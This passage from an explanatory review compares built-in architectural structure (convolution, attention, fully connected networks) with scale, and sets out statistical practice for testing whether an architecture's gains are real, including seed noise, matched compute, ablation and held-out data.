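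d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, have a different argument. Very large convolutional networks can fit their training images perfectly and still do well on new ones. Very large fully connected networks can fit the same images perfectly and then do much worse on new ones. Both kinds are large and both learn by gradient descent, so d'Ascoli and colleagues put the difference down to the architecture. The sample-efficiency proofs for convolutions support them, at least for artificial tasks.

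Part of this disagreement is about how much data and compute are available. Sutton is writing about decades of falling computing costs, while a hospital with 5,000 scans has to train a model now. Both sides need to know how quickly the advantage of built-in structure fades as data and compute grow, and whether the structure ever starts to hurt performance.

### Fully connected networks with 12 million pictures

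Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, tried something close to the most general option. They trained fully connected networks on pictures of at most 64 by 64 pixels. The networks had residual connections but no structure specific to images.

The table shows the percentage of test images that one six-block network classified correctly, and includes ResNet18, a small convolutional network, for comparison. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories. In the pre-trained versions, the network first trained on about 12 million other labelled images and then briefly on the task itself. Augmentation means adding randomly flipped, cropped and blended copies of the training images.

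| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, task images only | 58.1 | 30.5 | 8.7 |
| Fully connected, task images with augmentation | 75.4 | 50.4 | 31.7 |
| Fully connected, pre-trained without augmentation | 69.9 | 43.0 | 15.2 |
| Fully connected, pre-trained with augmentation | 91.5 | 76.4 | 38.7 |
| ResNet18, task images with augmentation | 93.2 | 75.6 | 69.7 |

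Pre-training with augmentation brought the fully connected networks roughly level with ResNet18 on the two small datasets, and a network twice as deep reached 94.2% on CIFAR-10. The comparison favors the fully connected networks, because ResNet18 was not pre-trained. Twelve million extra images can make up for the lack of convolution on these tasks, but a convolutional network might have improved with them too.

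The gap stayed wide on ImageNet. ResNet18 had the advantage of full-size pictures, but the position of objects also seems to contribute. When Bachmann and colleagues averaged the deeper network's predictions over 100 random crops of each picture, its score rose from 43.3% to 51.5%. They suspect the network was poor at locating objects away from the centre, which a convolution would help with.

The third row of the table suggests that the amount of data is not all that matters. A network trained on 12 million images without augmentation did worse on CIFAR-10 than one trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images with augmentation. The designer adds flipped and shifted copies of the images knowing that a shifted cat is still a cat. This puts the designer's knowledge into the data instead of the architecture, which Bachmann and colleagues call an indirect inductive bias.

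Weaker structure also changes how to divide extra compute between model size and data. For fully connected networks, Bachmann and colleagues found that the best number of weights grows roughly as $C^{0.35}$ and the best number of examples as $C^{0.65}$, where $C$ is compute. With 100 times the compute, the network should be about 5 times larger and train on about 20 times as many examples. For transformers trained on text, researchers usually find that both should grow about tenfold.

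### Convolution against attention at equal compute

Around 2020, vision transformers began to replace convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and combines them with attention, so it builds in fewer assumptions about pictures than a convolutional network does. Many researchers took its success as evidence that less built-in structure works better once there is enough data, though the comparisons were often between a new transformer and an old convolutional network. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) showed that a convolutional network with updated design choices could compete with the best vision transformers of the time.

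Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, extended the comparison to much more computation. They pre-trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled images and fine-tuned them on ImageNet. Their largest network reached 90.3% accuracy after about 110,000 core-hours on TPU-v4, one of Google's AI chips. Published vision transformers had reached 90.2%, 90.3% and 90.45%, and Smith and colleagues estimated that training these would take 120,000, 130,000 and 280,000 core-hours on the same chip. The comparison is approximate, since the transformers had used a slightly different set of images and the convolutional networks suited that chip.

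Smith and colleagues say that their result reinforces the bitter lesson, because compute and data mattered most for any "sensibly designed" model, by which they mean one that can express enough functions and through which gradients pass stably. But convolution was at least no handicap with 4 billion images, which counts against a popular version of the lesson, that built-in structure holds a network back at scale. Bachmann and colleagues point out that vision transformers also build in a lot of structure, by cutting a picture into patches and processing each patch with the same weights.

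*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) found a similar pattern using a different measure, how well a network's internal activity matches responses in the primate visual system. Convolutional networks matched fairly well even before training. Networks with weaker built-in structure needed more training data to catch up, and the differences shrank with enough data.

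### Learning the structure from data

A third option is to start from a general network and let it learn the useful structure during training. Neyshabur removed convolution's two restrictions, shared weights and small patches, one at a time, and most of the benefit turned out to come from the small patches. A network with eight convolutional layers scored 88.8% on CIFAR-10 after 400 passes through the training images. It scored 86.1% with separate weights for each patch, and 64.8% with every input connected to every output. For a network with a single, very wide convolutional layer, trained for 4,000 passes, the scores were 87.1%, 85.9% and 78.6%, in the same order.

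Neyshabur then tried to get a fully connected network to find the patches. The training method, called β-LASSO, keeps shrinking the weights and sets the small ones to exactly zero, so a connection survives only if it is useful enough. The network reached 85.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about what multi-layer convolutional networks achieved around 2013. The best earlier fully connected network that Neyshabur knew of had reached 78.62%. The surviving connections were mostly local, although the network had been given no information about which pixels were neighbours.

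The reasoning behind β-LASSO is that a network with a short description should do better on new data. A standard theorem makes this precise. If $|d|$ is the number of bits needed to describe the network and $m$ is the number of training examples, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

$$\text{error on new data} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{|d| + \log(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

At 16 bits per weight, Neyshabur's eight-layer convolutional network, with 1.45 million weights, takes about 23 million bits. With 50,000 training examples, the square root in the bound is about 15 for this network and about 200 for the fully connected version, which has 256 million weights. An error rate can't exceed 1, so neither value limits it. Neyshabur accepts that counting weights gives a very loose bound, and uses it only as a guide to which kind of architecture will do better. This worked for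 the four kinds in the study, where architectures that needed fewer weights to fit the training data did better on new images when scaled up to about a billion weights.

d'Ascoli and colleagues looked at when in training the structure matters. They trained a three-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and saved copies along the way. They rewrote each copy as a fully connected network that computes the same function, with zeros for the missing connections, and trained it further without restrictions. An ordinary fully connected network of the same size got 57.5%. A network rewritten from an untrained convolutional one got about 62.5%, so the starting point alone was worth something. The original convolutional network ended at about 72%, and the networks rewritten after about 20 passes through the data ended higher still.

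Even in those networks, the connections outside the original patches stayed weak, at no more than 8% of the overall size of the weights, compared with 97% in the ordinary network. So a fully connected network has good solutions close to the convolutional ones, but gradient descent doesn't find them from an ordinary start. d'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that convolution helps mostly early in training, by leading gradient descent to a good region. Their method isn't practical, because the rewritten network can take several orders of magnitude more memory. The designer also still had to supply a preference for few connections in one experiment and a convolutional start in the other.

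### When the better architecture loses every small test

In Neyshabur's experiments the ranking of architectures stayed the same at every size. If that were always so, researchers could choose an architecture with small, cheap runs. Scaling laws show how it can fail. Suppose that two architectures have these reducible losses, meaning the part of the loss that more compute can remove:

$$L_1 = 2\,C^{-0.05} \qquad\qquad L_2 = 2.2\,C^{-0.06}$$

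The second starts out worse but improves faster. The losses are equal when $C^{0.01} = 2.2/2 = 1.1$, which means $C = 1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000 units of compute.

| Compute | First architecture | Second architecture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 2.200 |
| 100 | 1.589 | 1.669 |
| 1,000 | 1.416 | 1.454 |
| 14,000 (approximately) | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 1 million | 1.002 | 0.960 |
| 100 million | 0.796 | 0.728 |

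The second architecture performs better only above the crossing. At 100 million units, the first would need about six times as much compute to match it. A researcher limited to 1,000 units would find the second architecture 2.7% worse and probably drop it.

The crossing point is also hard to predict. If the second curve started at 2.3 instead of 2.2, less than 5% higher, the crossing would move to $1.15^{100}$, or about 1.2 million units.

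Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, found that architectures can change rank as real language models get larger. They trained over 100 models from ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion weights, on the same text, and then fine-tuned them on language tasks. One of the ten was the Evolved Transformer, which an automated search had found. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, it scored slightly higher than the standard transformer at the two smallest sizes (57.1 to 56.9 and 66.2 to 65.3), but lower at the next size (70.5 to 74.0) and at the largest (78.3 to 81.5).

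Tay and colleagues also fitted a line to each architecture's text-prediction scores against compute. The standard transformer had the steepest slope among the variants they list, at 0.54, although it wasn't the best at every size. The Evolved Transformer's slope was 0.44. The slope was 0.25 for the Performer, which uses a cheaper approximation of attention, and 0.08 for ALBERT, which uses one set of weights for all its layers. They advised caution about using an architecture that drastically changes attention for an expensive run. That advice is now dated, since the recent hybrid models perform well without most of the attention layers.

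The same experiments are a problem for the view that only the dataset matters, because models trained on the same text can predict it equally well and still differ a lot after fine-tuning. Three of the models had the same loss on held-out text, 1.61. One was a standard transformer with 738 million weights. The other two had about 2.9 billion weights each: a Funnel Transformer, which shortens the sequence as it passes through the layers, and an MLP-Mixer, which combines the input words with fully connected layers instead of attention. After fine-tuning on the same tasks, the standard transformer scored 78.3 on SuperGLUE, the Funnel Transformer 68.0 and the MLP-Mixer 58.9. This doesn't refute Betker's claim, which is about models that have trained for long enough to converge.

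### How much efficiency came from architecture

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, based on 231 language models between 2012 and 2023, that the compute required halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). Over about a decade, that reduces the compute required by a factor of roughly 22,000.

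In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the improvements that make up the factor of 22,000. They took a transformer with 3.6 million weights and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, a procedure called ablation. A newer activation function accounted for a factor of 1.17 and a newer position encoding for 1.44. Moving normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network, from after each block to before it accounted for 1.87.

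The separate factors also multiply to 21.7, but all the changes together, including the step from an LSTM to a transformer, gave a factor of only 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T. Measuring each part by swapping it out of a modern design can therefore exaggerate its contribution.

Most of the missing efficiency seems to come from a difference in slope. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million weights, and fitted the reducible loss of each:

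$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = 39.7\,C^{-0.067} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{transformer}} = 86.2\,C^{-0.093}$$

In these fits, as in the two invented curves, the curve with the larger starting value also has the steeper slope. The curves would cross at around $10^{13}$ arithmetic operations, far below the range used for the fits, so the transformer was already ahead in the experiments. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. A transformer with its components set back to roughly 2017 had an exponent of −0.089, nearly the same slope as a modern one, so the later refinements tested helped by about the same factor at every size.

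Extended to the compute budgets of 2023, the fits give a factor of 352 for the move from LSTMs to early transformers, 3.7 for a better balance between model size and training data, and 2.6 for everything else. These multiply to about 3,360. The change of architecture accounts for 72% of that total on a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors become shares that add up.

The total is much less certain than the decomposition suggests. The LSTM runs stopped below $10^{17}$ operations, so the 2023 figure depends on extending the line by about five orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls heroic. With the losses at $10^{16}$ operations held fixed, the total would be 485 if the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller and 35,860 if it were 25% larger. An earlier version of the study had a total of 6,930. Gundlach and colleagues add that people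 have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper slope. Their finding that the two large changes account for most of the gain is more robust than the total.

If the decomposition is roughly right, both camps can cite it as support. Architecture mattered enormously, but nearly all of its contribution came from the switch to the transformer, and little came from the many small adjustments researchers have made since. That switch was arguably towards generality, because a transformer doesn't have to fit the past into a fixed-size memory.

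A changing slope also makes the rate of progress depend on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only some of their weights for each token. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of about 2. Published rates vary for other reasons too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year. In its post, Epoch AI also counts training after the initial stage and guesses 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

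None of the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues varied the data. Beren, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that much of what forecasters count as better algorithms is really better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by pairing public model designs with public text collections, both from 2019 to 2025, and scoring the trained models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With $10^{19}$ operations, the newest data was worth a factor of 12.0 and the newest model design a factor of 3.7. The design factor includes the optimiser and other training settings, so the architecture's share may be smaller.

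Better designs and better data mostly helped independently, since adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. But their compute savings didn't multiply. Separate savings of 12.0 and 3.7 times would multiply to about 44 times, while Patel and Han's combined rate of 1.57 times a year compounds to only about 15 times over six years.

This is the best support so far for something like Betker's view, though at a small scale. Patel and Han suspect that filtering text carefully matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare. They also think efficiency is the wrong measure of what model research achieved. Much of that research went into keeping training stable and fitting it into memory as models grew, which made it possible to use more compute.

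Most of the improvement in the top language models came from more training compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that their training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold, far more than the gains from techniques, whether common to all developers or specific to one company. Technique accounted for much more of the improvement in small, efficient models.

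If the gains from an architecture grow with compute, a shortage of compute both limits the benefit of better algorithms and makes them harder to discover. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms add to a model's capabilities only while there is enough training compute to exploit them, so even a large leap in algorithms would have limited effect until more compute arrived. Gundlach and colleagues point out that discovery suffers because an architecture that is worse at small sizes but better at large ones looks like a failure to anyone who can only do small runs.

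## Searching by hand and testing whether a gain is real

Small runs can hide a better architecture, because scaling curves cross. They can also make a design look better than it is. The new design may have had better settings, more weights or a luckier random start than the old one. A careful researcher searching by hand rules these out in roughly this order:

1. Tune the existing design, known as the baseline.
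2. Change one thing.
3. Give both designs the same number of weights and the same compute.
4. Train both several times with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the training data.
5. Repeat the comparison at larger sizes.
6. Remove or replace parts of the new design to see which of them matter (ablation).
7. Score the final choice once, on data that played no part in the search.

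Leaving out a step rarely causes a visible error. The published gain just fails to appear when someone else tries the design.

### Tuning the baseline

An LSTM carries a memory from step to step. At each step it multiplies the memory by a forget gate, a number between 0 and 1 that it computes from the input, and then adds new information. In a 2014 comparison, a simpler design called the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, outperformed the LSTM on a set of tasks. Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever then searched for an architecture better than both in *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures* (2015).

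Their automated search made random changes to existing designs and kept the best. Each new design first had to learn to repeat five symbols, which an LSTM learns in under four minutes. About 1,000 of the 10,000 designs passed, and the program tried each of these with 220 settings on average. The best designs resembled the GRU, and none beat both the LSTM and the GRU under all conditions.

The most useful finding was that gradient descent can connect distant inputs much more easily when the forget gate's offset starts at 1 instead of 0. The gate is a weighted sum plus this offset, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. With small random weights and an offset of 0, the gate starts near 0.5, so the memory of an input roughly halves at every step, and about 0.001 of it remains after ten steps. With an offset of 1, the gate starts at about 0.73, and about 0.04 remains.

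The new offset raised the LSTM's accuracy on an arithmetic task from 89.2% to 90.2%, past the GRU's 89.6%. It also closed a little over half of the gap between the LSTM and the GRU in predicting the next character of artificial XML code. Part of the GRU's apparent advantage therefore came from poor initialisation of the LSTM. The paper that introduced the forget gate had recommended this offset in 2000, but Jozefowicz and colleagues found that many practitioners didn't know about it.

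A poorly chosen learning rate can mislead in the same way. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested a gate that multiplies the output of attention by numbers between 0 and 1. In a 48-layer model, the gate lowered perplexity from 7.421 to 7.288 at a learning rate of 0.004. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.) At a learning rate of 0.008, perplexity was 9.195 without the gate and 7.325 with it. Someone who had tried only the higher rate would have credited the gate with an improvement of 1.87 instead of 0.13. Tolerating a high learning rate is an advantage, but a fair comparison uses the best result of each design.

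### Changing one thing at a time

Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, compared the standard LSTM with eight variants, each with a single change. One variant had no forget gate, and another had no peephole connections, which feed the contents of the memory to the gates. They tested all nine designs on three tasks: recognising speech sounds, reading handwriting and predicting the next chord in Bach chorales. They trained each design on each task with 200 randomly chosen settings, for a total of 5,400 training runs and about 15 years of time on a single processor.

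Greff and colleagues then compared the best tenth of the runs for each design. No variant was significantly better than the standard LSTM, meaning by more than chance would easily explain. Removing the forget gate or the output activation function made it significantly worse on all three tasks. Removing the peephole connections made no significant difference, so the standard design didn't need them.

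The separate searches make this result more convincing because the learning rate alone accounted for more than two thirds of the variation in test scores. If all nine designs had shared one learning rate, the comparison might mostly have shown which designs that rate suited.

When a design changes in two ways at once, its inventor may credit the wrong change for an improvement. SwitchHead, for example, uses a gate to choose between several "experts" inside each attention head. Qiu and colleagues cut the number of experts to one, which left nothing to choose between, and a substantial gain remained, so much of the benefit apparently came from the gate.

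Comparisons that isolate one change are rare in the reports that accompany new models. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) sampled 40 technical reports of open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download. Of these, 28 contained a total of 73 claims of something new in architecture or training. Only 19 claims were supported by a comparison of models with and without the new part at the same size, trained on the same data for the same number of tokens. Another 20 had a comparison that changed other things too, and 34 had none. Language models classified the claims, and a third model had to settle 33 of the 73, so the exact counts are uncertain. An untested claim may be true, but a reader can't tell how much of the finished model's performance comes from the new part.

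### Matching weights and compute

A new part usually brings extra weights, and extra weights usually help whatever they are for. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, dealt with this neatly. The fully connected part of a transformer layer normally computes $\max(0, xW_1)W_2$, which takes two tables of weights. Shazeer tried several gated versions, including this one, called SwiGLU:

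$$(\text{Swish}(xW) \otimes xV)\,W_2$$

Swish is a smooth activation function, and $\otimes$ multiplies matching entries, so one set of numbers acts as a gate on the other. This version uses three tables of weights instead of two, so Shazeer compensated by cutting the number of neurons in the middle from 3,072 to 2,048. With 768 numbers going in and coming out, both versions have the same number of weights, about 4.7 million, since $2 \times 768 \times 3072 = 3 \times 768 \times 2048$.

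SwiGLU lowered the loss from 1.997 to 1.944 in short training runs. Shazeer did four of these runs for each design, and the standard deviation of the loss was 0.005 for the original and 0.010 for SwiGLU, so the improvement was several times the noise. After full training, the loss was 1.677 for the original and 1.636 for SwiGLU.

The alternative is to enlarge the baseline. In a model with 15 billion weights, the gate of Qiu and colleagues added 201 million and lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. Adding the same number of weights as extra attention heads lowered it only to 5.953, and adding 400 million as extra experts lowered it only to 5.964. A much smaller gate, with one number per head and 1.6 million weights in all, reached 5.792, so size explains little of the improvement.

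Sometimes two architectures cannot be matched in size, computation and speed all at once. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) compared a standard transformer of 223 million weights with dozens of modified ones. The Switch Transformer, which uses only some of its weights for each token, had 1.1 billion weights but needed about as many operations as the standard model. The Universal Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly, had only 84 million weights but needed almost four times as many operations as the standard model. The mixture of softmaxes slightly lowered the final loss but completed 36% fewer training steps per second. Whether such a design is an improvement depends on whether memory, computation or time is most limited.

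Greff and colleagues chose not to match the number of weights across designs. They argued that designs use their weights differently, so a fixed number may suit one better than another, and they let each random search choose the size. This is reasonable for finding out how well each design can do, but it can't show which is more efficient. It helps readers when a paper reports any added weights or computation next to the gain. For example, the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) reports that a set of extra residual connections lowered the loss by 0.032 with 0.05% more computation.

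### Seed noise and the luck of the winner

Seed noise, the variation in score between runs with different seeds, can be as large as the gains researchers publish. Gencoglu and colleagues cite work by Reimers and Gurevych, who found that changing the seed alone could produce statistically significant differences between leading methods.

Trying many variants makes the problem worse, because the researcher keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose 20 variants are equally good and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the highest score is on average 1.87 standard deviations, or about 0.019, above the mean through luck alone. The average gap would be 0.012 with 5 variants, 0.025 with 100, and 0.032 with 1,000.

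In practice the variants differ a little. Suppose their true quality also varies, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The winner's expected lead is then about 0.021, but only part of it is real:

$$\frac{0.005^2}{0.005^2 + 0.01^2} = \frac{1}{5}$$

The winner is on average only about 0.004 better than a typical variant. If the researcher trains every variant four times and averages the scores, the noise halves. The winner's apparent lead falls to 0.013, but half of that lead is now real, so the winner is on average 0.0066 better than a typical variant. Its true advantage is larger than before because chance has less effect on which variant wins. Retraining only the winner with new seeds takes less compute, and the new scores are not biased in its favour as long as the researcher leaves out the run that made it win.

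Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) accounted for both noise and selection in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They tested 19 changes to a transformer with 1.2 billion weights and scored each by its average accuracy on twelve benchmarks. Three runs of the baseline scored 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%, a standard deviation of 0.21 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a gain under about half a point could be noise.

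If none of the 19 changes had any effect, and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or about 62%. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a result counted only if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 0.26% of the time. Six changes looked helpful at first, and two of them passed this test. Softpick, which sets all below-average attention weights to zero, raised accuracy by 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, which moves one of the normalisation steps, raised it by 0.7 points.

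Even this calculation may overstate the evidence, because it treats the noise as known when it was estimated from three runs. Zhao and colleagues also compared three runs of Softpick with the three baseline runs, using a test that allows for this uncertainty. The test gave a probability of 0.53%, which is good evidence for a single change chosen in advance but does not meet the threshold for testing 19 changes. The evidence of harm is much stronger. Replacing softmax with a function that scores each token independently lowered performance by 16 points, far more than noise could explain.

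Repeating a run doesn't expose a quirk in the code that every run shares. *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers* (2026) examined the two residual connections in each transformer layer, one around attention and one around the fully connected part. In the first implementation, removing either connection hurt a small model as much as removing both, with a loss of about 3.35. In a second, more controlled implementation, a model that kept only the attention connection reached a loss of 1.580, while one that kept only the other still got 3.350. Eight seeds gave nearly the same numbers each time, even though the first result came from a detail of the code.

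In the larger models of the same study, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.012 with both connections and 0.355 with only the attention connection. Noise measured on the baseline therefore may not apply to every variant.

Large models are too expensive to train repeatedly, and only 4 of Türkoğlu's 40 reports mention more than one training run. As a compromise, Narang and colleagues trained each design five times for an eighth of the usual number of steps to measure the noise, and once to the end.

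### Larger sizes and other people's code

Narang and colleagues wanted to know why so few of the many proposed changes to the transformer had caught on. They put the changes into one codebase, trained each model on the same text and tested it on language understanding, summarising and question answering. In a separate experiment, they trained each design from scratch to translate English into German. Most of the changes didn't meaningfully help. The ones that did were mostly small changes, such as a new activation function, changes that made the model larger or slower, or changes that had originated in the same codebase.

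The last group suggests that some gains depend on unreported details of the code, but mistakes in reimplementing the other changes could produce the same pattern. To check for such mistakes, Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all confirmed that the reimplementation was correct.

Shazeer's gated layers did carry over. SwiGLU had lowered the final loss by 0.041 in the original experiments, and Narang and colleagues measured a drop of 0.049. The two results are not fully independent, since Shazeer took part in both studies and both used the same library. The SuperGLUE scores agree much less. SwiGLU gained 1.8 points in the first study and 4.3 in the second. GELU, an ungated activation function that barely affected the loss in either study, gained 0.2 points in the first and 4.1 in the second. A baseline score that was low by chance in the second study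 could explain both large gains, because every variant is compared with the same baseline.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer changes, then retested some of them in a model with 3 billion weights. There HybridNorm, one of their two winners, failed on all three seeds they tried, with the numbers in the network blowing up between steps 2,800 and 3,500. This is a known weakness of its kind of normalisation in deep networks, and the larger model had 28 layers instead of 24.

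The seven promising changes that trained successfully all beat the baseline again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, but their order changed considerably. Softpick fell from first to sixth, and a combination that had been within the noise at 1.2 billion weights came first. Small runs were therefore more useful for discarding bad ideas than for ranking good ones. The 3-billion-weight baseline was also a single run, so some of the seven gains may again come from one low baseline score.

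The choice of metric matters as well as the size of the change. The function that lowered accuracy by 16 points raised the validation loss by only 2.4%, so someone who looked only at the loss would have thought it had only narrowly failed.

One weakness of these studies is that they gave every design the settings that suited the baseline. Narang and colleagues argue that a useful change should work without special tuning. They did try 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, but only two improved on its first result. Its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the standard transformer's 2.182.

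But other designs may need different settings or a more faithful implementation. Zhao and colleagues found that attention residuals, which let each layer choose among the outputs of earlier layers, lowered accuracy by 6 points. *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that they lowered the loss of a 7-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model from 2.814 to 2.785. Hyper-connections, which carry several parallel streams between layers, also did badly in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, whose code could not accommodate one part of the original design. *DepthBench* (2026) reports that hyper-connections improve with depth better than most alternatives, but are sensitive to training settings and may need finer tuning of the learning rate at each size.

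The gate of Qiu and colleagues is another example. Zhao and colleagues tested it with a normalisation step called QK-Norm, and the pair scored 48.55%, within the noise of the baseline. QK-Norm alone scored 48.82%. However, Zhao and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0003 and 23 billion training tokens, while Qiu and colleagues used rates of 0.004 and above for models of similar size and at least 400 billion tokens. The gate helps partly by making high learning rates safe, so it would help less at a low one.

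Zhao and colleagues asked whether a change helps when someone adds it to an existing recipe, which is what a busy engineer wants to know. Greff and colleagues asked how good each design can get, which matters to someone choosing the architecture for an expensive run. A design that doesn't improve an existing recipe can still perform well at its best.

*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes the newest protocol, in which everyone compares designs on the same data at five compute budgets, from $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations. Researchers can choose among three levels of tuning. At the lowest level, the new design inherits the baseline's model sizes and settings, which takes five runs. The middle level tries four to six model sizes at each budget, which takes 20 to 30 runs. The highest level also tunes the learning rate and the batch size (how much data the network processes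 between updates), which takes 320 to 480 runs if each is tested at four values. A design that resembles the baseline can use the lowest level, because the same settings probably suit both.

Next, researchers train models of about a billion weights on 150 billion tokens, then on 10 billion tokens of longer texts. Wang and colleagues compare only finished runs, because the ranking of designs can change near the end of training, when the learning rate falls. It remains uncertain whether a gain will hold in much larger models, but a gain that appears at five budgets and again in a longer run is less likely to be due to luck than a gain at one budget.

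### Ablation and explanations written afterwards

Gencoglu and colleagues complain that in graduate student descent, "an explanation is forged" after a design works, and researchers then write it up as if it had come before the result. They call this HARKing, short for hypothesizing after the results are known.

Explaining a design's success after the fact doesn't test the explanation, because an inventive researcher could have explained the opposite result just as well. Failed attempts also go unreported, so a reader can't tell whether a successful design was the best of 3 or the best of 300. The best of 300 would owe much more of its lead to luck. Other groups also waste time retrying ideas that have already failed.

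Gencoglu and colleagues propose that journals review a study's hypothesis and plan before anyone runs the experiments, with reviewers suggesting improvements and the journal publishing the results whatever they are. They accept that this wouldn't suit every paper, mainly because good reviewers are scarce. The ArchSpace platform has a milder version, in which contributors publicly announce the change, the reasons for it and the test plan, then include the failed trials in their final submission.

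Shazeer's paper is a good argument against insisting on a hypothesis. Shazeer gave no reason for the success of gated layers, attributing it to "divine benevolence", and would have had to invent an explanation or wait if journals had demanded one in advance. The result held up because the experiment compared models with the same number of weights, included repeated runs and found an effect well above the noise. SwiGLU became a standard part of language models, including the baseline that Zhao and colleagues used. Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the reasons for its success as poorly understood, and examines how gating affects optimisation as a possible explanation.

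Exploration without a theory is therefore a legitimate way to find things. It becomes misleading when researchers hide how many things they tried, or present a guess about the cause as part of the finding. A guess made afterwards can still gain support if it leads to new experiments.

Qiu and colleagues did this for their gate. They suggest two reasons why it works. Inside each attention head, two linear steps follow one another, and together they can do no more than a single, rather restricted linear step. A gate between them adds a non-linearity, so the pair can express more. The gate's values are also mostly close to zero, which lets the network filter out information that the current token doesn't need. They trained altered versions of the model to test these ideas:

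| Version | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 |
| Gate between the two linear steps | 5.761 |
| Gate after both linear steps | 6.017 |
| Gate with values limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 5.900 |
| Gate with the same values for every input | 5.917 |
| Normalisation between the two steps instead of a gate | 5.847 |
| Added linear term between the two steps, with no activation function | 5.882 |

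Most of these results fit. The gate has almost no effect after both linear steps, where it can't add a non-linearity between them. It helps less when its values can't get close to zero. Normalisation, another non-linearity, gives much of the benefit with hardly any extra weights.

The last row fits less well, because that version adds no non-linearity between the steps yet achieves more than half of the full gain. Some of that gain may come from its additional weights, but simply enlarging the model helped much less, so non-linearity is probably only part of the explanation. The table also gives only one value per version, with no spread between seeds, so the smaller differences are hard to interpret.

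Qiu and colleagues also found that the gate cut the share of attention the model directed to the first token of the text from 46.7% to 4.8%. The gated model performed better on texts much longer than those in training, too. They suspect the two effects are connected but say they have no rigorous explanation for the link.

### Keeping some data untouched

A researcher who keeps whatever scores well on the validation data gradually fits the search to the quirks of those examples, so the final score should come from a separate test set. Greff and colleagues followed this rule.

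Other careful studies are less strict about this. Shazeer, like Narang and colleagues, saved the fine-tuned model at regular intervals, chose the best-scoring copy and reported its score on the same data used to choose it. Narang and colleagues had about 100 copies to choose from for each SuperGLUE result. This selection inflates all the scores. It distorts comparisons between designs less, since every design's score is chosen the same way, but a design whose scores fluctuate more will benefit more.

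A public benchmark has the same problem on a larger scale. Thousands of researchers score their models on the same test images and publish the ones that do well. Gencoglu and colleagues argue that this has in effect turned the test set into another validation set. As evidence, they cite Benjamin Recht and colleagues, who collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and found that existing models were 4 to 15 points less accurate on them.

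Selection alone can't easily explain such a large drop. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so for a model with a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 10000}$, or 0.3 points. Among 1,000 such models, the highest score would exceed the true accuracy by at most about 1 point on average, and by less in practice because the models tend to fail on the same images. Researchers who adjust a model step by step in response to its test score can overfit faster than this, so the calculation doesn't rule out a larger effect.

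Recht and colleagues repeated the experiment with ImageNet and concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Models that scored higher on the old images also generally scored higher on the new ones. If the progress had come mainly from fitting the old test set, the newest models should have lost their lead. The retests therefore suggest that years of trial and error on these benchmarks did find better image classifiers, although the published accuracies overstated how well these classifiers would do on new images. They are much weaker evidence for ranking two models a fraction of a point apart, because seed noise and the choice of test images can still determine which scores higher.

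## Automated search over a fixed set of structures

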